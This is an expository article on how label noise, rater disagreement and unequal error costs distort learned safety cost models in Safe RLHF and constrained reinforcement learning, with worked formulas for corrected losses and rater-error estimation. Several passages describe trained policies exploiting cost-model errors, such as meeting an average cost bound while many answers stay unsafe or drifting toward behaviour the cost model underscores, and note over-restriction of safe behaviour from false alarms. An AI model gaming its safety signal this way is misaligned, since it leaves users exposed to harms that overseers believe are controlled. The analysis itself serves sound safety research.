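# Label noise, rater disagreement and unequal error costs in human safety labels

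## How human safety labels become a learned cost

A human safety label is a person's judgment about whether something an AI system did, or might do, is safe. Developers collect many such labels on chatbot answers, simulated driving clips and robot movements. They use the labels to train a cost model, a separate model that scores how unsafe a response, a state or a whole stretch of behaviour is. They then train the main system to earn reward for doing its task while keeping its cost scores low. Mistakes in the labels can therefore affect how the finished system behaves.

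Sometimes an engineer can write the cost by hand. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026) study in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a simulated robot incurs a cost of one at every time step at which it moves too fast. Writing a cost function for a self-driving car is harder. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) that it would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other dangerous manoeuvre, and account for all nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Its designer would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Someone watching the car, however, can often just say that a manoeuvre was unsafe. A cost function for chatbot answers is even harder to write, because the danger lies in what the words mean.

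### The constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. A developer could subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but would then have to fix in advance how much danger a unit of task success is worth. The constrained version keeps the two quantities apart:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ b

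Here b is the cost budget, which is 25 units per episode (one complete run) in Tetteh and Fleming's tasks. Many algorithms solve the problem with a multiplier, λ, that sets the weight of cost against reward. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is over budget, which makes the policy more cautious, and lowers λ once the average falls below budget. Training therefore finds the weight, but someone still has to choose b and supply the cost.

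### Two kinds of label

A rater gives a binary safety label by marking a clip 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. For example, a rater might mark a few seconds of simulated driving 1 because a car turns left across an intersection and clears an oncoming motorcycle by only a metre. A comparative safety label records which of two clips the rater judges safer. If the car in a second clip waits at the same intersection for the motorcycle to pass, the rater might judge that clip the safer of the two.

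Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, collected binary safety labels from people for simulated driving at an intersection and through a U-turn. The raters also compared pairs of clips, but on how well the car completed its task rather than on safety, because safety comparisons are often scarce and expensive to gather. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving car company Waymo asked trained raters to score three possible paths for the same moment of real driving. Each path starts with ten points and loses two for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A ranking built from those scores only approximates a comparative safety label, because a safe but hesitant path also loses points.

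*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. Answer A declines and mentions the legal risks, while answer B is complete and well organised. The binary labels are 0 for A and 1 for B. The comparative safety label favours A, although B would be preferred on helpfulness alone.

Binary labels separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, but a slightly unacceptable answer gets the same label as a catastrophic one. Comparisons rank answers by safety without showing which are acceptable, since the safer of two answers can still be dangerous.

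### The Safe RLHF cost model

Safe RLHF uses both. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, combined the constrained problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a chatbot on people's preferences between its answers. Researchers still use their work as the baseline for newer methods.

Safe RLHF takes its annotation scheme from a sister project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In the first stage, raters check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics". They mark the answer "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, raters see several answers to one question, with their safety marks, and rank them once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. Because the rankings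 are separate, raters don't have to decide how much helpfulness a given harm is worth, and this raised agreement between them. Each question in Safe RLHF has three to six answers, which yields three to fifteen pairs.

The cost model itself is a language model, LLaMA-7B, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, C. Higher means more harmful. For a pair in which raters ranked B as more harmful than A, training minimises this loss:

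loss = −log σ(C(B) − C(A)) − log σ(s(B) · C(B)) − log σ(s(A) · C(A))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sign s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is pairwise and shrinks as B's score rises above A's. The other two are classification terms, which shrink as the scores of answers marked unsafe rise above zero and the scores of answers marked safe fall below it.

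Suppose the model scores B at 2 and A at −1, and the raters marked B unsafe and A safe. With natural logarithms, the pairwise term is 0.05 and the classification terms are 0.13 for B and 0.31 for A, for a total of 0.49. Training would reduce the total mostly by lowering A's score, since it is closer to zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The pairwise term alone cannot determine where safe ends, because adding 100 to both answers' costs leaves the difference between them, and so the term, unchanged. Dai and colleagues fix the zero point by imagining, for every question, an answer on the border between safe and unsafe that has a cost of zero. A mark of "unsafe" then becomes a comparison in which the real answer is more harmful than the imagined one, so a single cost can be trained on both binary labels and pairwise comparisons. If the real answer has cost C, the modelled probability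 that a rater would mark it unsafe is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). This probability is 0.88 for a cost of 2 and 0.5 for a cost of zero. Whether observed frequencies match these probabilities has to be tested.

### From a rule for every answer to a rule for the average

The goal that Dai and colleagues wrote down first was strict: maximise helpfulness while keeping C at or below zero for every answer to every question. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with a condition on the average:

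average C + d ≤ 0

A larger margin d requires a lower average score. The margin was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, so the average score in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower. A single answer that scores −3 has a modelled probability of about 5% of being unsafe.

A bound on the average cost allows individual unsafe answers. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which satisfies the bound with d = 0, even though the second answer is plainly unsafe. Adding a margin of 3, so that the average must be −3 or lower, would reject this pair but still accept the same unsafe answer alongside one with a cost of −12. Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation. They also produced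 it in training, where a model that already met the average bound, although nearly half its answers were unsafe, did not improve with further training under that bound. Their remedy counts only costs above zero, so very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones.

In Safe RLHF, negative scores make it easier for a policy to stay within its average cost budget despite some high-cost episodes, but this can happen without them. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of 10 more, its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming measured this effect in a simulated navigation task. Policies trained with CPO, a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

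How much this matters in practice depends on the spread of the costs. By the crowdworkers' own marks, three rounds of Safe RLHF cut the share of harmful answers on Dai and colleagues' evaluation questions from 53.08% to 2.45%, so the average bound did not prevent large gains. But the bound guarantees nothing about the remaining harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, because rare and severe harms barely move an average. Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to provide one.

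### Slips, unclear rules and differences of values

A missed hazard is an unsafe item that a rater or model marks as safe, and a false alarm is a safe item that either one marks as unsafe. Both terms apply only if the item has a correct label. So does label noise, the general name for recorded labels that differ from the correct ones. Rater disagreement means only that different people gave the same item different labels, whether or not a correct label exists. Raters can disagree in at least three ways.

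A tired rater may overlook a motorcycle at the edge of the frame and mark the clip safe. She would correct the label if she were shown the clip again.

Raters may disagree because the rule is unclear. The instructions for the driving clips might leave open whether a near miss counts as unsafe or only a collision does. Similarly, Dai and colleagues describe the category "controversial topics, politics" as discussions on divisive topics or political ideologies. A rater who reads that description literally would put a balanced summary of the abortion debate in the category, while a rater who asks whether the summary creates any risk would label it safe, and both would be following their instructions.

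Raters may also hold different values. For example, if a chatbot explains to a drug user how to lower the risk of an overdose, one rater may think the answer saves lives and another may think it condones drug use. Both raters understand the rule and the answer in the same way but disagree about what counts as harm.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes these cases as error, ambiguity and subjectivity. They need different repairs. Retraining helps a careless rater but not people who face an ambiguous instruction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts both lapses and unclear guidelines as noise because better procedures can remove both. That grouping is reasonable as a guide to repairs, but an unclear rule leaves some items with no correct label until somebody completes the rule. Where values differ, completing it means choosing whose values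 will count.

Slips do not seem to be the main source of disagreement, at least about chatbot answers in general. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found conflicting judgments on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those conflicts to pure error. The datasets cover overall preference, so the proportions may differ for safety labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), even board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate.

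Labels can also be noisy without visible disagreement. If every rater overlooks the same motorcycle, their labels agree but are wrong. In the smaller release of BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 question-answer pairs, only one rater labelled each pair, so no disagreement could show up.

### Where the errors enter

All three kinds enter when a rater marks an item safe or unsafe. They look identical in the labels because each is a 0 where another rater, or the same rater on another day, would have put a 1.

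The ranking stage can multiply labeling errors. Under the BeaverTails rules, every answer marked safe must rank above every answer marked unsafe. A dangerous answer mistakenly marked safe therefore outranks milder answers correctly marked unsafe, unless someone in the second stage flags it for the research team. One mistake then corrupts a binary label and several comparisons, so the pairwise term is no longer an independent check on the classification terms.

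Quality control has different effects on slips, unclear rules and conflicting values. In Safe RLHF, the research team re-examined at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels. This catches slips, and regular meetings with the annotation firm could settle unclear rules. When raters' values differ, however, the check pulls the labels toward the research team's own view. Dai and colleagues gave this risk as one reason for not requiring complete agreement.

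Fitting the cost model can carry a rater's mistake into the scores. If a rater had wrongly marked answer B, with its score of 2, as safe, its classification term would have been 2.13 instead of 0.13, and training would have lowered the score. When a question has six answers, B appears in up to five pairs, and the wrong mark is repeated in each. Fitting can also add errors that no rater made. Chirra and colleagues ask the evaluator to call a driving segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe, a rule they chose for consistency. Their method then gives every moment the label of its segment, so the harmless seconds before a near collision are falsely labelled unsafe. Shorter segments reduce these false alarms but require more labelling.

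In the last stage, the labels affect the policy only through the cost model. Suppose missed hazards have lowered all the model's scores by one point. The bound on the average score is then one point looser than it looks, as if d had been reduced by one. False alarms tighten the bound in the same way and lead to over-restriction, which means blocking or avoiding safe behaviour. Errors are seldom so uniform, and a policy trained to maximise reward can drift toward whatever behaviour the cost model scores too low.

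Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the learned reward and cost accumulate when an agent acts over many steps. In their driving tests with human feedback, evaluators judged 63% of the behaviour to be safe under an adapted version of Safe RLHF, and 85% under a method that learns the policy directly from the labels, without a cost model. The result fits their argument, but the two methods differ in more than the cost model, and the evaluators saw only ten trajectories per method for each of three training seeds.

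## What wrong labels do to a learned cost, in theory

A cost model can learn a great deal from labels that are often wrong, as long as the mistakes follow a simple pattern. One pattern that suits safety labels has two flip rates. The rate μ is the chance that a rater marks an unsafe item safe, and ν is the chance that a rater marks a safe item unsafe. Theorists call the noise class-conditional if μ is the same for every unsafe item and ν is the same for every safe one. Raters would then overlook a head-on collision as often as a near miss in the corner of the frame. This is unrealistic, but the assumption makes the mathematics easy.

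The theory also assumes that every item has a correct label, so when raters hold different values, someone has to choose which label counts as correct before the formulas apply.

### What class-conditional noise changes

Let η be the probability that an item is truly unsafe, given everything the model can see of it. A rater can end up marking the item unsafe in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the rater notices, which has probability (1−μ)η, or it is safe and the rater raises a false alarm, which has probability ν(1−η). The probability of an "unsafe" label, η̃, is the sum:

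η̃ = (1−μ)η + ν(1−η) = (1−μ−ν)η + ν

This is a straight line in η, and it slopes upward when μ + ν is below 1. An item that is more likely to be unsafe is then also more likely to be labeled "unsafe", so a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly ranks the items correctly.

The learned probabilities are wrong, however. Suppose raters miss 30% of hazards and raise false alarms on 5% of safe items. Then η̃ = 0.65η + 0.05. An item that is certain to be hazardous gets a learned probability of 0.70, one that is certain to be safe gets 0.05, and one with even odds gets 0.375. A cut-off of one half on the learned probability corresponds to a true probability of 0.69.

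In *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021) faced the same situation in astronomy, where they had to separate gamma rays from other particles without reliable labels. They point out that under class-conditional noise, noisy labels are enough to learn the scores, so the only difficulty is finding the decision threshold. A small set of clean labels would suffice to tune it.

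Safe RLHF bounds the average cost, so it needs accurate cost values as well as the right order. Its cost C stands for a probability σ(C). If only the classification terms shaped the scores, a perfect fit to the noisy labels in the example would keep every cost between −2.94, where σ(C) is 0.05, and 0.85, where σ(C) is 0.70. With a margin of d = 3, no policy could then meet the bound, however safe its answers. With d = 0, a policy could meet it even if 77% of its answers were certainly unsafe, because each safe answer would offset more than three unsafe ones. Real cost models also train on comparisons and never fit perfectly, so these figures illustrate the direction of the distortion rather than its likely size.

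When μ and ν are equal, the noise is uniform and a stronger result holds. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof of it, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. If raters flip every label with probability ρ, a classifier with true error rate R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

ρ + (1−2ρ)R

The classifier with the fewest true errors therefore also has the fewest expected disagreements with the noisy labels. But the noise shrinks the differences between classifiers by a factor of 1−2ρ, so the number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows as 1/(1−2ρ)². That is 2.8 times as many labels at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

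This result doesn't hold when the rates are unequal. At the earlier rates of 30% and 5%, each missed hazard adds only 0.4 expected disagreements with the noisy labels, because raters often missed the hazard too, while each false alarm adds 0.9. A classifier that misses ten hazards therefore adds 4 expected disagreements, and one that raises six false alarms adds 5.4. The first scores better against the noisy labels, even though it makes more mistakes and misses more hazards.

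Even for uniform noise, the result concerns counts of errors, whereas cost models minimise a smooth loss. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved that a loss tolerates uniform noise if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. The logistic loss used in Safe RLHF doesn't meet this condition: the two values add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to 2.25 at a score of 2. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, mistakenly list logistic loss among those that do. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, Ghosh and colleagues also cite counterexamples in which logistic loss fails under uniform noise. How much this matters depends on how flexible the model is. A model that can match η̃ everywhere still finds the right boundary, because under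 uniform noise η̃ crosses one half exactly where η does. A more limited model can't match η̃ everywhere, and a few confidently wrong labels can shift its boundary.

### The corrected loss

If the flip rates are known, a developer can undo the distortion during training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how. Let L₁ be the model's ordinary loss on an item if the correct label is unsafe, and L₀ its loss if the correct label is safe. They replace these with

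for an item marked unsafe: L̃₁ = [(1−ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1−μ−ν)

for an item marked safe: L̃₀ = [(1−μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1−μ−ν)

The replacement is unbiased, which means that its average over the raters' random mistakes equals the loss on the correct label. A truly unsafe item gets an "unsafe" mark with probability 1−μ and a truly safe one with probability ν, so the averages are

truly unsafe: (1−μ)L̃₁ + μL̃₀ = [(1−μ)(1−ν) − μν]L₁ / (1−μ−ν) = L₁

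truly safe: νL̃₁ + (1−ν)L̃₀ = [(1−μ)(1−ν) − μν]L₀ / (1−μ−ν) = L₀

In each line the unwanted loss cancels and the square bracket equals 1−μ−ν.

For example, an unsafe answer with a cost of 2 has logistic losses of L₁ = 0.13 and L₀ = 2.13. If raters miss 30% of hazards and wrongly flag 5% of safe answers, the corrected loss is −0.80 when a rater marks the answer unsafe and 2.28 when a rater misses the hazard. The average, 0.7 × (−0.80) + 0.3 × 2.28, equals L₁ up to rounding. The correction makes each hazard that raters caught pull the score up harder, which compensates for the ones they missed.

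*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative, as it is here, even when the original loss is always positive. For logistic loss, the correction adds a linear term to the ordinary loss, which keeps it convex and so easy to minimise for simple models. But the loss on an item marked unsafe then keeps falling without limit as the score rises. Over many similar items, those marked safe stop the score from rising indefinitely. A large network that can memorise single items may not be limited in this way.

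The correction fails as μ + ν approaches 1 because it divides by 1−μ−ν. The multiplier 1/(1−μ−ν) is 1.5 in the example, but 10 when the rates add up to 0.9. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the part of the error due to a limited sample grows in proportion to this multiplier. That part typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a multiplier of 10 requires about a hundred times as many labels. When the rates add up to 1, η̃ equals ν for every item, so the labels contain no information. Diochnos adds that one of the rates may exceed one half if the sum stays below 1. Raters who miss 60% of hazards can still supply useful labels if they seldom raise false alarms.

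Mistakes about the rates grow in the same way. Suppose a developer believes that both rates are 0.45, but μ is 0.47. A definite hazard is then labeled "unsafe" 53% of the time, and the correction turns this into a probability of (0.53 − 0.45)/0.10, or 0.8, instead of 1. The error of two percentage points in μ produces an error of 20 points in the probability.

Natarajan and colleagues' theory assumes the noise rates are known, although in their experiments they tuned the rates on held-out data. They later extended the method to errors of unequal cost in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018).

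### Where the flip rates come from

One way to estimate the two error rates is to use raters' labels on items whose true class is certain. Raters mark an item that is definitely unsafe as unsafe with probability 1−μ, and one that is definitely safe as unsafe with probability ν. Poyiadzi and colleagues use the term "anchor points" for items whose true probability of being unsafe is known. To test whether the two rates differ, they use items that are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Raters mark such an item unsafe with probability (1−μ+ν)/2, which equals one half only if μ = ν. If μ is 30% and ν is 5%, this probability is 0.375.

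*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates error rates without hand-picked items. It takes the lowest predicted probability of a label anywhere in the data as the rate at which raters wrongly assign that label. This works only if the data include some items of each class that are beyond doubt. For safety labels, μ will also come out too low if subtle hazards are harder to spot, because the hazards beyond doubt are usually the blatant ones, which raters seldom miss.

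Another method uses several raters per item. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Its model gives each rater a separate table of error rates. With binary safety labels, the table for rater j reduces to two numbers, μⱼ and νⱼ.

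The estimation is circular, and the algorithm goes round the circle until the numbers settle:

1. For each item, take the share of raters who marked it unsafe as a first guess at the probability that it is unsafe.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and work out how often each rater missed hazards and raised false alarms, along with the overall share of unsafe items.
3. Use these rates to recompute the probability for each item, giving more weight to reliable raters, and return to step 2.

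Weighting labels by each rater's error rates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose 10% of clips are unsafe. One careful rater misses 20% of hazards and raises false alarms on 1% of safe clips, while two hasty raters each miss 60% and raise false alarms on 5%. The careful rater marks a clip unsafe and the other two mark it safe. Her label multiplies the odds that the clip is unsafe by 0.8/0.01, or 80. Each of the other labels multiplies them by 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, because a "safe" label from someone who misses most hazards is weak evidence. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the model gives a 78% probability that the clip is unsafe.

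Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as slow but sure. However, *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes that it finds a local maximum of the likelihood, so a poor first guess can lead to a poor answer.

The method needs at least three raters per item because two produce too few frequencies to determine the unknowns. Two raters produce three independent frequencies: how often both say unsafe, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. The model has five unknowns, which are two rates for each rater and the share of unsafe items. With three raters, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) reaches the same minimum from a general rule that C classes require 2C−1 labels per item. Even with three raters, a solution that swaps "safe"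 and "unsafe" fits equally well, so analysts have to assume that raters are right more often than wrong. The method cannot be used on the smaller release of BeaverTails, which has only one rater per pair.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that raters err independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly that, once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't change the probability that another will make the same one. Suppose each of three raters misses 30% of hazards. If they err independently, all three miss the same hazard only 2.7% of the time. But if they miss those hazards because a parked van hides the motorcycle, all three miss the same 30%. Their labels then agree perfectly, and the model estimates their error rates as zero. Adding more raters who watch from the same camera angle would strengthen the apparent evidence for that estimate.

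Unclear rules can also produce shared errors, since raters may misread an instruction in the same way. Differences in values are another problem, because the model assumes each item has one true answer. If one rater consistently marks advice on safer drug use as unsafe and most others do not, the model estimates a high false-alarm rate for her and gives her warnings less weight on every topic. That is sensible if she is careless, but if she holds a different view of harm, it settles an ethical question by majority.

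### When some items are harder than others

In the Dawid–Skene model, each rater has one error rate for all unsafe items and another for all safe ones. Under instance-dependent noise, each item x has its own rates, μ(x) and ν(x). Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, consider this model more realistic because people are more likely to mislabel poor-quality or ambiguous items. In one common version, the noise is strongest near the boundary between the classes.

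The formula for the noisy probability still holds for each item, but the order of the items can now change. Suppose raters have a 5% false-alarm rate on two clips. The first shows a half-hidden motorcycle and has a 90% chance of being unsafe, but raters miss 60% of such hazards, so it gets an "unsafe" label 37% of the time. The second shows obvious tailgating and has a 60% chance of being unsafe, but raters miss 10% of such hazards, so it gets an "unsafe" label 56% of the time. A model that fits these labels perfectly ranks the tailgating clip as more dangerous than the motorcycle clip, and moving the threshold can't correct that order.

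A weaker guarantee holds if every flip rate stays below one half, a condition known as Massart noise, which Diochnos also covers. For items whose true class is certain, η̃ is then still on the correct side of one half. The labels therefore contain the information needed for a good classifier, although finding one can be computationally hard. Hazards that most raters overlook violate the condition, and they may be the most important ones for a safety system.

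Methods built for class-conditional noise can make matters worse. One popular technique trains a network briefly, then keeps only the items with the smallest losses, on the assumption that items with large losses are probably mislabeled. Berthon and colleagues tried it on artificial data with three classes arranged in rings, where 40% of labels were wrong and errors were more common toward the top of the plot. After ten rounds of training, the selected half of the data came mostly from the clean region at the bottom. With safety labels, the same filter would tend to discard subtle hazards and keep obvious cases.

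Noisy labels alone are not in general enough to recover the error rates for single items. Suppose that raters would mark one kind of clip unsafe 40% of the time. The clip could have a 40% chance of being unsafe, with raters who make no mistakes, or it could be definitely unsafe, with raters who miss the hazard 60% of the time, or it could be harmless but alarm 40% of raters. All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more clips of that kind, with one label each, will not show which is right. Under class-conditional noise, other items help because they have the same error rates, but here the rates may differ from item to item.

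More labels per item help in principle. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's rates. But the proof assumes the exact probabilities of the possible label combinations are known, and a single set of three labels is not enough to determine them.

Other methods rely on an assumption. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar items have similar flip rates. Nguyen and colleagues borrow extra labels from each item's nearest neighbours. Both approaches make sense when errors are scattered. But if raters overlook every half-hidden motorcycle, the neighbours of a mislabelled clip will have the same mistake. Berthon and colleagues ask for a confidence score with each label, giving the probability that it is correct. These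 scores can be wrong for the same reason as the labels, since a rater who never saw the motorcycle will be confident that the clip is safe.

A small set of gold labels, which experts provide and the developer treats as correct, adds outside information. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to train a model that predicts two flip rates for each item. The model uses these rates to estimate the true label from each noisy one. Training adjusts the rates until the recovered labels, paired with their answers, resemble the gold set as closely as possible. Each item's predicted rates then go into the corrected loss. The loss is unbiased if the two rates are correct and add up to less than 1 for every item. The gold set must include the kinds of hazard that raters miss, because the model learns from it what those hazards look like.

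Even a single overall μ takes some effort to measure. If experts find 100 unsafe items and raters missed 30 of them, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. When 5% of items are unsafe, experts have to check about 2,000 random items to find 100 unsafe ones. Checking only the items that raters marked unsafe would take less work, but it would find none of the unsafe items that raters missed.

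### Labels for whole segments

Some label errors come from the method rather than the rater. RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' driving method, labels every moment of a segment unsafe if the segment contains a hazard. If the evaluator misses no hazards, μ is therefore zero, while ν varies by state. Theorists call this one-sided noise, and Diochnos connects it to multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a bag of items rather than to each one.

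Chirra and colleagues copied the labels because training on the exact loss is unstable. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its moments, which approaches zero over a long segment. If a hundred moments are each 90% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.003%. The researchers therefore replaced the exact loss with an upper bound that treats every moment as a separate item.

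The best solution to the simplified problem gives a state an inferred cost of 1 if its estimated safety is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A state's estimated safety is the share of its appearances that fall in segments labelled safe. For example, suppose the state of a car approaching a junction at normal speed appears in 100 segments. If 30 of them are labelled unsafe because they contain a near collision, the state's estimated safety is 0.7 and its inferred cost is 0. If 60 are, its estimated safety is 0.4 and its inferred cost is 1, so the method treats the approach itself as unsafe.

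An unsafe state appears only in segments labelled unsafe, so its estimated safety is 0 and its cost is always 1. Some safe states also get a cost of 1. The inferred cost can therefore overstate the true cost of a policy but never understate it, and Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy within budget on the inferred cost is also within budget on the true one. However, the inferred cost can also rule out policies that are within budget on the true cost, and only single-step segments are certain to avoid this.

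The guarantee requires that every state appear somewhere in the labelled segments and that the evaluator miss nothing. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the cost of states that nobody has labelled, and the proof doesn't cover those estimates.

Suppose instead that the evaluator misses the hazard in a random fraction μ of unsafe segments. An unsafe state's estimated safety is then μ instead of 0, because that fraction of the segments containing it is labelled safe. If μ is 0.3, the estimate is still below one half, so the method tolerates these misses and, with enough data, still gives the state a cost of 1. Errors are more likely with little data. At the same miss rate, a state that appears only five times has a 16% chance of being mostly labelled safe, against about 2% for one that appears 25 times. If μ is above one half, the estimated safety is too, so the state gets a cost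 of 0, and more data makes this error more certain.

A low average miss rate offers no protection if the misses concentrate on particular hazards. If an evaluator catches nearly everything else but overlooks 70% of half-hidden motorcycles, the estimated safety of passing close to one will be 0.7. The policy then receives no penalty for doing so, which is the kind of error the guarantee was meant to exclude.

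Missed hazards also make the cost model less cautious about safe states. The junction approach that shared 60 of its 100 segments with a near collision had an estimated safety of 0.4. If the evaluator overlooks 30% of those near collisions, another 18 segments count as safe and the estimate rises to 0.58, which removes the false alarm. A cost model trained on a careless evaluator's labels may therefore look better on a count of false alarms.

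### Comparisons and near-ties

The pairwise term in Safe RLHF's loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for judgments between two options. It gives the probability that a rater judges answer B more harmful than answer A as

p = σ(C(B) − C(A))

The formula already includes label noise. If B has the higher true cost, raters who follow the formula still put the pair in the wrong order with probability 1 − p. This probability is 2% when the gap in cost is 4 and 27% when it is 1, and it approaches 50% as the gap shrinks to zero. Errors are therefore most frequent for near-ties, as in the version of instance-dependent noise that peaks near the boundary.

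This noise also sets the scale of the costs in the formula. If raters never disagreed about a pair, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. A gap of 2 means that 88% of judgments go one way, but it doesn't directly measure how much more harm B would do. For example, raters may agree equally strongly that a bomb recipe is worse than an insult and that an insult is worse than a greeting.

Raters also make mistakes unrelated to the gap, for example by clicking the wrong button. Suppose that such slips reverse each judgment with probability ε. The recorded judgment then names B with probability

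(1−ε)p + ε(1−p) = (1−2ε)p + ε

This is the earlier formula for binary labels with both flip rates equal to ε. For a true gap of 2, p is 0.88. With ε = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.2, or about 0.73, and a model fitted as if the labels were correct estimates a gap of 0.99, about half the true one. The table gives the estimates for other true gaps.

| True cost gap | Wrong order without extra flips | Learned gap, ε = 0.1 | Learned gap, ε = 0.2 |
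|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2% | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.19 | 1.39 |

Flipped labels shrink large gaps the most. With ε = 0.2, no learned gap can exceed 1.39, because raters who flip a fifth of their judgments never agree on more than 80% of them. An answer that is far more dangerous than its rival then looks only moderately worse. The learned gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If the true costs of A, B and C are spaced 2 apart, the labels imply a gap of 0.99 between neighbours but only 1.32 between A and C, so no single set of costs fits all three gaps.

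The corrected loss carries over to comparisons. Write L(B) for the ordinary loss when the label names B as the more harmful answer, −log σ(C(B) − C(A)), and L(A) for the loss when it names A. For a pair labelled B, the corrected loss is

L̃(B) = [(1−ε)L(B) − εL(A)] / (1−2ε)

This correction is unbiased for the same reason as before, and it restores the gap of 2 in the example if ε is known. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed it in 2024 for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

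The denominator 1−2ε causes the same problem as 1−μ−ν did. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction adds a constant, ε/(1−2ε), to the weight with which each comparison pushes the two scores apart. Without the correction, this weight is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. The added constant is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 4.5 at ε = 0.45, and it doesn't shrink. When each pair has only one label, the opposing pushes that should balance the constant have to come from other, similar pairs.

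Xu, Ye and colleagues instead include the chance of a flipped label in the predicted probability. Their loss is −log[(1−ε)p + ε(1−p)], where p is the model's probability for the recorded judgment and ε can differ from pair to pair. It has no denominator that can reach zero, and a pair with ε = 0.5 gets no weight. Labels that contradict the model also lose weight. If the model favours the opposite order by a gap of 2, the label's weight is 0.23 at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss. This protects the model from raters' slips, but it also slows learning when a rater has noticed a danger that the model hasn't learned to recognise.

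Both losses need an estimate of ε, which an ordinary pair can't provide. A recorded share of 73% fits a gap of 0.99 with no flips as well as a gap of 2 with 20% flips. Pairs with an obvious difference give a better estimate of ε, because hardly anyone would misjudge them except by a slip, so the share of wrong answers is close to ε. If raters are more careless on hard pairs than on obvious ones, the estimate will again be too low.

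No correction helps when two answers are equally harmless. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and both replies are fine, C(A) equals C(B), p is one half, and the label's direction carries no information about safety. Flipping some labels at random leaves p at one half. Many repeated labels would show that the gap is close to zero, but a single label pushes the two learned costs apart in a random direction.

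Ranking several answers at once multiplies the effect. A strict ranking of six answers yields fifteen pairs even when all six are harmless. Because the pairs come from one arbitrary order rather than fifteen independent choices, together they push one answer to the top and another to the bottom. A model with enough capacity can memorise that order.

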